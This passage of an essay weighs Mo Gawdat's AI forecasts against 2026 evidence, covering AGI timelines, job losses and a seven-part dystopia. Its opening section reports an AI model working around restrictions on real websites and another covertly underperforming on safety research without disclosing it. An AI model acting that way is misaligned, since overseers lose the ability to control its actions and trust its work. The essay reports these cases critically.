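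### Is nothing wrong with AI?

Gawdat insists that there is "absolutely nothing wrong with AI". Two disclosures from late 2026 make this hard to accept. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The underperformance coincided with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI accepted that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

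Gawdat could fairly answer that people are to blame, because the first dilemma led them to build these models in a hurry. But faults that people build into a machine by accident remain after a complete handover, which also removes the people who might have corrected them.

OpenAI's case is especially relevant to the general and his army. Gawdat's rescue depends on a machine that disobeys for good reasons, but in this case a model with apparent scruples did the job badly without objecting to its instructions or disclosing what it was doing. Many people would welcome that if the job were a massacre, but the same behavior would be dangerous in a machine that ran a country's hospitals.

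In *Broken Promises*, Gawdat asks readers to blame neither AI nor "the geeks that built the technology". He also recalls that, before ChatGPT, the AI field had made "almost no progress at all" on the control problem and had no way to protect humanity if something went wrong.

### Free yachts and one brain

Gawdat expects scarcity to end once AI is in charge. He told Bartlett that the cost of energy would tend to zero, robots would make and repair things, and "nanophysics" would replace assembly from components. In 10 or 12 years, he said, people could find an iPhone as easily as hunter-gatherers found berries. Free labour would make many things much cheaper, but it would not create more land by the sea. He also did not explain how the nanophysics would work.

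He considers the technology the easy part. Temerkhan (2026), in *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI*, reported that he told a press conference in Baku that the world could now create "the ultimate abundance". He saw the main obstacle as institutional and cultural, because those who manage the existing system may have little reason to change it. In the 2025 interview, he offered such people as many yachts as they liked if they would stop harming others. But Bartlett had already suggested that billionaires want status more than goods, and a yacht gives its owner little status if everyone can have one. Gawdat agreed that the appetite for power would survive the end of scarcity, and expected "more war". Abundance would not persuade such people to step aside, so AI would have to overrule them.

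For AI to rule, separate AIs would also have to agree with one another. Bartlett pointed out that China and the United States might each have an AI leader, and that the winner might be the country that told its AI to dominate. Gawdat agreed that this could happen while people still give the orders. After that, he said, AIs will not see themselves as belonging to a nation, and the world will end up with "one brain". In 2026 he again predicted that separate AIs would merge.

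An AI can pursue a goal that the Chinese government gave it without feeling Chinese. Two AIs with different goals might still merge if each expected to gain by it, but the terms would depend on their relative strength. When Bartlett asked whether an AI told to make America prosperous would take wealth from other countries, Gawdat had him look up "prosperity". Bartlett read out a definition that included wealth, health and well-being, and Gawdat concluded that true prosperity meant having these for everyone on Earth, although nothing in the definition required that.

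Bartlett came to accept the idea of one AI governing the whole world for everyone's benefit, as long as its directive was clear, but he worried about unintended consequences. He was right to worry, because there would be no second AI to detect a mistake or resist it.

### His remedies

For the years before the handover, Gawdat wants governments to regulate the use of AI and leave its design alone. Nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but cannot kill, he argues, but the law can punish people who kill with hammers. He would require labels on AI-generated content, and he approved of a Scandinavian plan to give people copyright over their own voice and likeness. (He thought it might be Norway's, but it was Denmark's.)

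Labels are a sensible response to deception, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act already included a duty to label deepfakes. But a hammer is a poor model for other AI risks, because AI can work around restrictions without its user's involvement, and punishing users does nothing about behaviour that no user asked for. Governments also regulate the design of cars and medicines, and Gawdat complained in 2023 that ChatGPT, unlike a new drug, needed no approval. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to check them for hidden loyalties. Both measures concern design, which matters because a law against coups is of little use after one has succeeded.

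His largest proposal is a "CERN of AI". He has asked governments such as those of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia to host the world's AI scientists, who would build AI for everyone. He told Nielson that rivals cooperate only when they fear mutually assured destruction or hope for what he calls mutually assured prosperity. A shared project would address the first dilemma, since nobody would need to race. But AI could give a member military power, which CERN's particle discoveries do not. Everything at his CERN would be open source, so it would also be available to the criminals he warned Nielson about, who would use AI only to break through security. If the project kept its best models closed, whoever controlled the site would have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

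The remaining remedies depend on individual conscience. Gawdat asks investors not to fund any AI they would not want used on their own daughters, such as sex robots, autonomous weapons and some trading platforms. The first dilemma implies that if one investor refuses, another will fund them. He advises everyone else to learn the tools, spend time with people, question what they are told and behave well where AI can learn from it. In Baku he proposed that schools set one task without AI, a much harder one with it, and then a problem humanity has never solved.

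People's good behaviour may have less influence on AI as training changes. Gawdat told Nielson that models increasingly learn from the output of other models. He still hopes to influence them by publishing his conversations with Trixie where other systems will read them. He also expects a "teenage" AI to decide that its parents are stupid and work things out for itself. If it does, people's example matters less, and his argument again depends on the minimum energy principle.

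### Can people avoid the dystopia?

All these remedies assume that people can still change something, although Gawdat says there is "no escaping" the dystopia. He partly explained this to Nielson, saying that by "inevitable" he means only that he is convinced, and that he is convinced because the dystopia has already begun. A treaty might still end it halfway, perhaps after a first disaster frightened governments into signing one. On this reading, it is too late to avoid the dystopia, but its length and severity could still be "completely within our hands". He even told Bartlett that utopia could come "immediately" if people kept their own evil in check.

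That removes the contradiction in the wording, but Gawdat's remedies still conflict with his forecast of a rescue by AI. If AI rule ends the dystopia, and the race brings AI rule, a treaty that slows the race could prolong the suffering. Someone who fully trusted step 6 would want leaders to hand power to AI as soon as possible. Gawdat's appeals for cooperation and good parenting make more sense if it matters who builds the AI and what they teach it, but in that case a kind ruler is not guaranteed. He told Nielson he sometimes worries that capitalists will hear his warning and "change the tactics", but he was sure the handover would come even if they did.

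## The 2026 revisions and the record so far

Gawdat returned to Bartlett's programme on 1 June 2026 and pushed back one of his main dates, the arrival of AGI. In August 2025 he had expected it in "2026, latest". He now gave the end of 2027 as the latest date, roughly what he had said in 2023. He also repeated his claim that his own AGI had already arrived. In The Singju Post's 2025 transcript he says "my AGI has already happened", because AI could do everything he could do, and do it better. Later in the same answer he turns to superintelligence, as if the question of AGI were settled.

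A delay of about a year is small for a forecast like this, but it affects the rest of the schedule. If AGI arrives only in December 2027, it cannot cause a decline that begins earlier that year. A "clear slip" in 2027 would then have to come from AI short of AGI or from the wars he had used to explain the date.

### Jobs, weapons and entrepreneurs

In June 2026 Gawdat put a date on the job losses he had forecast a year earlier, saying that 30% of jobs in some sectors would be gone by 2028. The episode description gave the figure as 30% of jobs by 2027, a far bigger claim because it wasn't limited to some sectors. About 160 million people work in the United States, so losing 30% of all jobs would mean losing 48 million. Losing 30% of the country's roughly 2.8 million customer service representative jobs would put about 840,000 people out of work.

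Gawdat expected robots to start replacing manual labour by 2030, in line with his earlier estimate of three to five years. He also promised a good life for "those who make it to 2038". A dystopia of 12 to 15 years could be over by then if counted from August 2025, but not if counted from 2027.

Two of his opinions changed more than his dates did. He now ranks autonomous weapons above job losses as a danger, and he says everyone can be an entrepreneur. In 2025 he ridiculed that idea when the investor Peter Diamandis and others suggested it, asking how a truck driver replaced by an autonomous truck, or a single mother with three jobs, was supposed to start a company. AI has since made it cheaper to build a product, but the driver would still need savings to live on and, as with the breathwork retreats, customers with money.

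### Barcelona, a late book and a film

In a September 2026 talk in Barcelona, Gawdat was more cautious about the present and bolder about the near future. Kostas Vlachakis (2026) reported the talk for the Greek site Techblog under a headline that translates as *The world will be unrecognisable by the end of 2027*. Gawdat told the audience that jobs were not disappearing the way the headlines claimed. He said companies had so far mainly replaced call centre workers, and several had brought people back after losing money and customers. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had similarly reversed 45 job cuts linked to a voice bot.

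Gawdat's explanation was that people inside the industry are about a year ahead of everyone else. They already see AI producing results in mathematics, science and programming, while the public waits for easier ways to use it, much as most people waited for Windows and the Mac before buying a computer. He predicted an "agentic explosion" within a few months, or a year at most. The most important part would be teams of 20 or 1,000 agents that work for days or weeks on one problem, including how to improve AI itself.

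The insiders have a lead, since developers hold back models stronger than the ones they sell. But better interfaces will not remove every obstacle. A company that dismissed its call centre staff and lost customers already had the product, but the product did not do the job well enough.

His own startup, Emma, was due to open on 1 October. He said that it was already worth $100 million, that AI served as its marketing chief and chief of staff, and that building it in 2022 would have taken about 400 engineers four years. Emma is a limited model for the new entrepreneur, because few displaced workers have been Google executives or have millions of podcast listeners.

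Gawdat also claimed in Barcelona that autonomous weapons had been the most widespread use of AI in the previous year. That is wrong by number of users, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. He may have meant money or harm, but Vlachakis reports no figure for either.

*Alive*, a guide to preparing for 2027, should set out the seven parts of the forecast in full, but it has not been published yet. The German bookseller Schweitzer gave a publication date of 15 October 2026 and a length of 288 pages. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln lists the same hardback for 25 February 2027 at 400 pages, and Booktopia lists the Australian e-book for 2 March, so the book will reach readers after 2027 has begun.

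FACE RIPS seems to remain in the book despite the delay. Booktopia's description mentions a section on how AI will redefine "seven key pillars of life", including freedom, accountability and the economy. The Apple Books listing for *Alive* also advertises a thirteen-step framework for coping. But Akademibokhandeln's page contradicts the forecast: "The rise of superintelligence is inevitable. A dystopian future is not." Publishers often write such copy, so this may not be Gawdat's wording. Still, its outlook is much closer to that of *Scary Smart* than to his "no escaping that" remark.

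In the documentary *Chasing Utopia*, Gawdat asks what life alongside AI will be like and which threats it poses. Coyote PR's *AI Doc "Chasing Utopia" is hitting UK cinemas this May* announced a release in select British cinemas from 15 May 2026, and Gawdat's website lists it as a 2026 film. But in September he said it would come out by the end of the year and that he had shown it to heads of state first. He probably meant a wider release. At the end of November he spoke in Baku about abundance and schools, and Temerkhan's report of the event contains no new dates.

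### The dated claims

| Claim | Made | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furlough schemes like those of the pandemic | June 2023 | June 2024 | Missed |
| AGI "2026, latest" | August 2025 | End of 2026 | Missed on the strict definition, arguable on the loose one; Gawdat has moved the date |
| "Escalating signs" of dystopia | August 2025 | 2026 | Too vague to score |
| "A clear slip" | August 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due, and too vague to score |
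| AGI at the latest | June 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |
| An "agentic explosion" | September 2026 | September 2027 | Open, but he gave no measure |
| A world unrecognisable from today's | September 2026 | End of 2027 | Too vague to score |
| 30% of jobs gone in some sectors | June 2026 | 2028 | Open; depends on the sectors |
| A trillionaire | August 2025, June 2026 | Before 2030 | Likely; Elon Musk had about $850 billion in February 2026 |
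| Robots start replacing manual labour | June 2026 | 2030 | Already true if any replacement counts |
| A good life for "those who make it to 2038" | June 2026 | 2038 | Too early to score |

Gawdat's claim about a trillionaire looks the most likely to come true. Forbes put Musk's fortune at about $850 billion in February 2026, after his rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI. A further rise of less than a fifth would make him a trillionaire, and a higher SpaceX share price could provide it. But Gawdat said that someone would become a trillionaire "because of AI investments", and much of Musk's wealth comes from rockets and cars. Gawdat also told Bartlett that there were probably many secret trillionaires already, which would mean the forecast had come true before he made it.

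The claim about robots is also weak, because robots have been replacing manual workers for decades. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American areas whose industries adopted more industrial robots after 1990 lost jobs and pay as a result. Gawdat himself pointed out in 2025 that driverless cars were replacing drivers in California. A useful forecast would include the number of workers robots will replace and their occupations.

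### Has AGI arrived?

By Gawdat's strict definition, AI that does any task better than humans, AGI has not arrived. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, reported 2.5% for the best agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is rapid progress for 13 months, but the best of these models still falls short of the professional standard on nearly six projects in ten.

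The looser definition, AI that does most tasks better than most people, is harder to rule out. The index compares AI with professionals, and most people could not design a building or animate a product at all. For work done on a computer, one could reasonably say that AI already meets this definition. But Gawdat said in 2025 that plumbing was safe for five to ten years, so by his own estimate AI will not do every task better than humans by the end of 2027 unless the definition leaves out manual work.

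The opposite has happened in mathematics, where AI has moved far ahead of people before catching up with them in other fields. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, though Retraction Watch reported that it withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), put the number of problems the model had attempted at about 4,000. That is a success rate of only about 9%, but no mathematician could make progress on 372 research problems in so short a time. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

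Gawdat had told Bartlett that AI becomes superintelligent "the minute you pass AGI", with an IQ of 250 against 200 for the cleverest human. But AI has reached genius in mathematics while still failing at many freelance jobs, so its abilities don't fit a single scale on which a machine must pass ordinary ability before it reaches genius. A single date for AGI is therefore a poor guide to when a particular worker is at risk.

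### One measure for each part of FACE RIPS

**Economics.** American unemployment was 4.3% both in August 2025, when Gawdat made the forecast, and in January 2026. The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline.

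The study compares workers within the same companies, so a bad year for an employer cannot explain the gap. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might still have hurt young programmers in particular. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and colleagues found no clear disruption across the whole workforce, and noted that the mix of occupations had begun to shift before ChatGPT. Both findings can be right, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small share of the total. Of the seven parts, this one has the best evidence that AI is causing harm, but the harm is much smaller than Gawdat's 30%.

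**Human connection.** In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. The survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, and lonely people have more reason to try an AI friend. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

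Young people were also spending less time together long before AI companions could have contributed. According to the US Surgeon General's *Our Epidemic of Loneliness and Isolation* (2023), Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 40 in 2020. The pandemic explains some of the fall.

**Reality.** Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). AI plainly caused this increase, but it is less clear whether it deceived more voters, because some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while others used it to fabricate speeches by their opponents.

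By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose its use. That strengthens Gawdat's case for compulsory labels. But distrust is much older than AI-generated video. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted the news media fell from 72% in 1976 to 28% in 2025.

**Freedom.** Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, counted 2024 as the 19th consecutive year of decline in global freedom. The decline began in 2006, so AI did not start it. But AI can make repression easier. In *Freedom on the Net 2023*, Freedom House identified at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech that the authorities dislike. Nobody has worked out how much of the overall decline this accounts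 for.

**Accountability.** Gawdat complained that nobody can make AI developers explain themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their data, their models and the models' effects. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some criteria in 2025, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. AI companies are by definition responsible for what they disclose, but a rise and a fall over two years are not enough to establish a long-term trend.

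**Innovation and business.** If AI turns everyone into an entrepreneur, more people should be starting companies. Americans filed about 3.5 million business applications in 2019 and 5.5 million in 2023, according to the Census Bureau. The jump came in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Many applications never lead to a company with employees, so the figures are weak evidence of whether displaced workers can earn a living this way.

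**Power.** The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimated that the richest 0.001% of adults, fewer than 60,000 people, own over 6% of the world's wealth, up from almost 4% in 1995. AI has recently added to some of the largest fortunes by raising share prices, but most of the period since 1995 predates that effect. Gawdat's claim also covers the power that cheap drones give to small groups, which wealth data don't measure.

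### What to measure in 2027

"A clear slip" is too vague, because some war, recession or disputed election is likely in any year, and a believer could cite it as confirmation in December 2027. "Unrecognisable", read literally, is so strict that the forecast is bound to fail. A fair test requires a change larger than the existing trend and some evidence that AI caused it. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but they would prevent either side from choosing its evidence afterwards.

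| Part | What would count in 2027 | Evidence that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Freedom House records declines in more than 73 countries, its figure for 2020 | Its country reports blame AI surveillance or censorship in at least ten of them |
| Accountability | The average transparency score falls below 37 on unchanged criteria | The index covers only AI companies |
| Connection | The share of young people with no strong friendship in person rises from 7% to 10% | Researchers follow the same people and find losses mainly among those who already used AI companions |
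| Economics | The employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations widens by another ten percentage points | The gap appears within the same companies |
| Reality | A court or election authority annuls a national vote | The ruling names AI-generated material as a reason |
| Innovation | A leading developer releases a model that AI designed without people choosing the experiments | The developer publishes the record of the work |
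| Power | Forbes and Bloomberg both put one person above $1 trillion | AI companies account for most of that person's gains since 2022 |

One or two of these could happen in an ordinary bad year, but four or more in the same year would count as a clear slip. A score of 95% on the Remote Labor Index would be a reasonable minimum for the strict definition of AGI, though the index covers only work done on a computer.

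The forecast for 2028 needs a named occupation. Customer service is a good choice because Gawdat says replacement has gone furthest there, and because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the occupation to shrink by only about 5% over a decade. A 30% fall by the end of 2028 would far exceed that projection. If employers are on course for a fall of that size, about a fifth of the jobs should be gone by the end of 2027.
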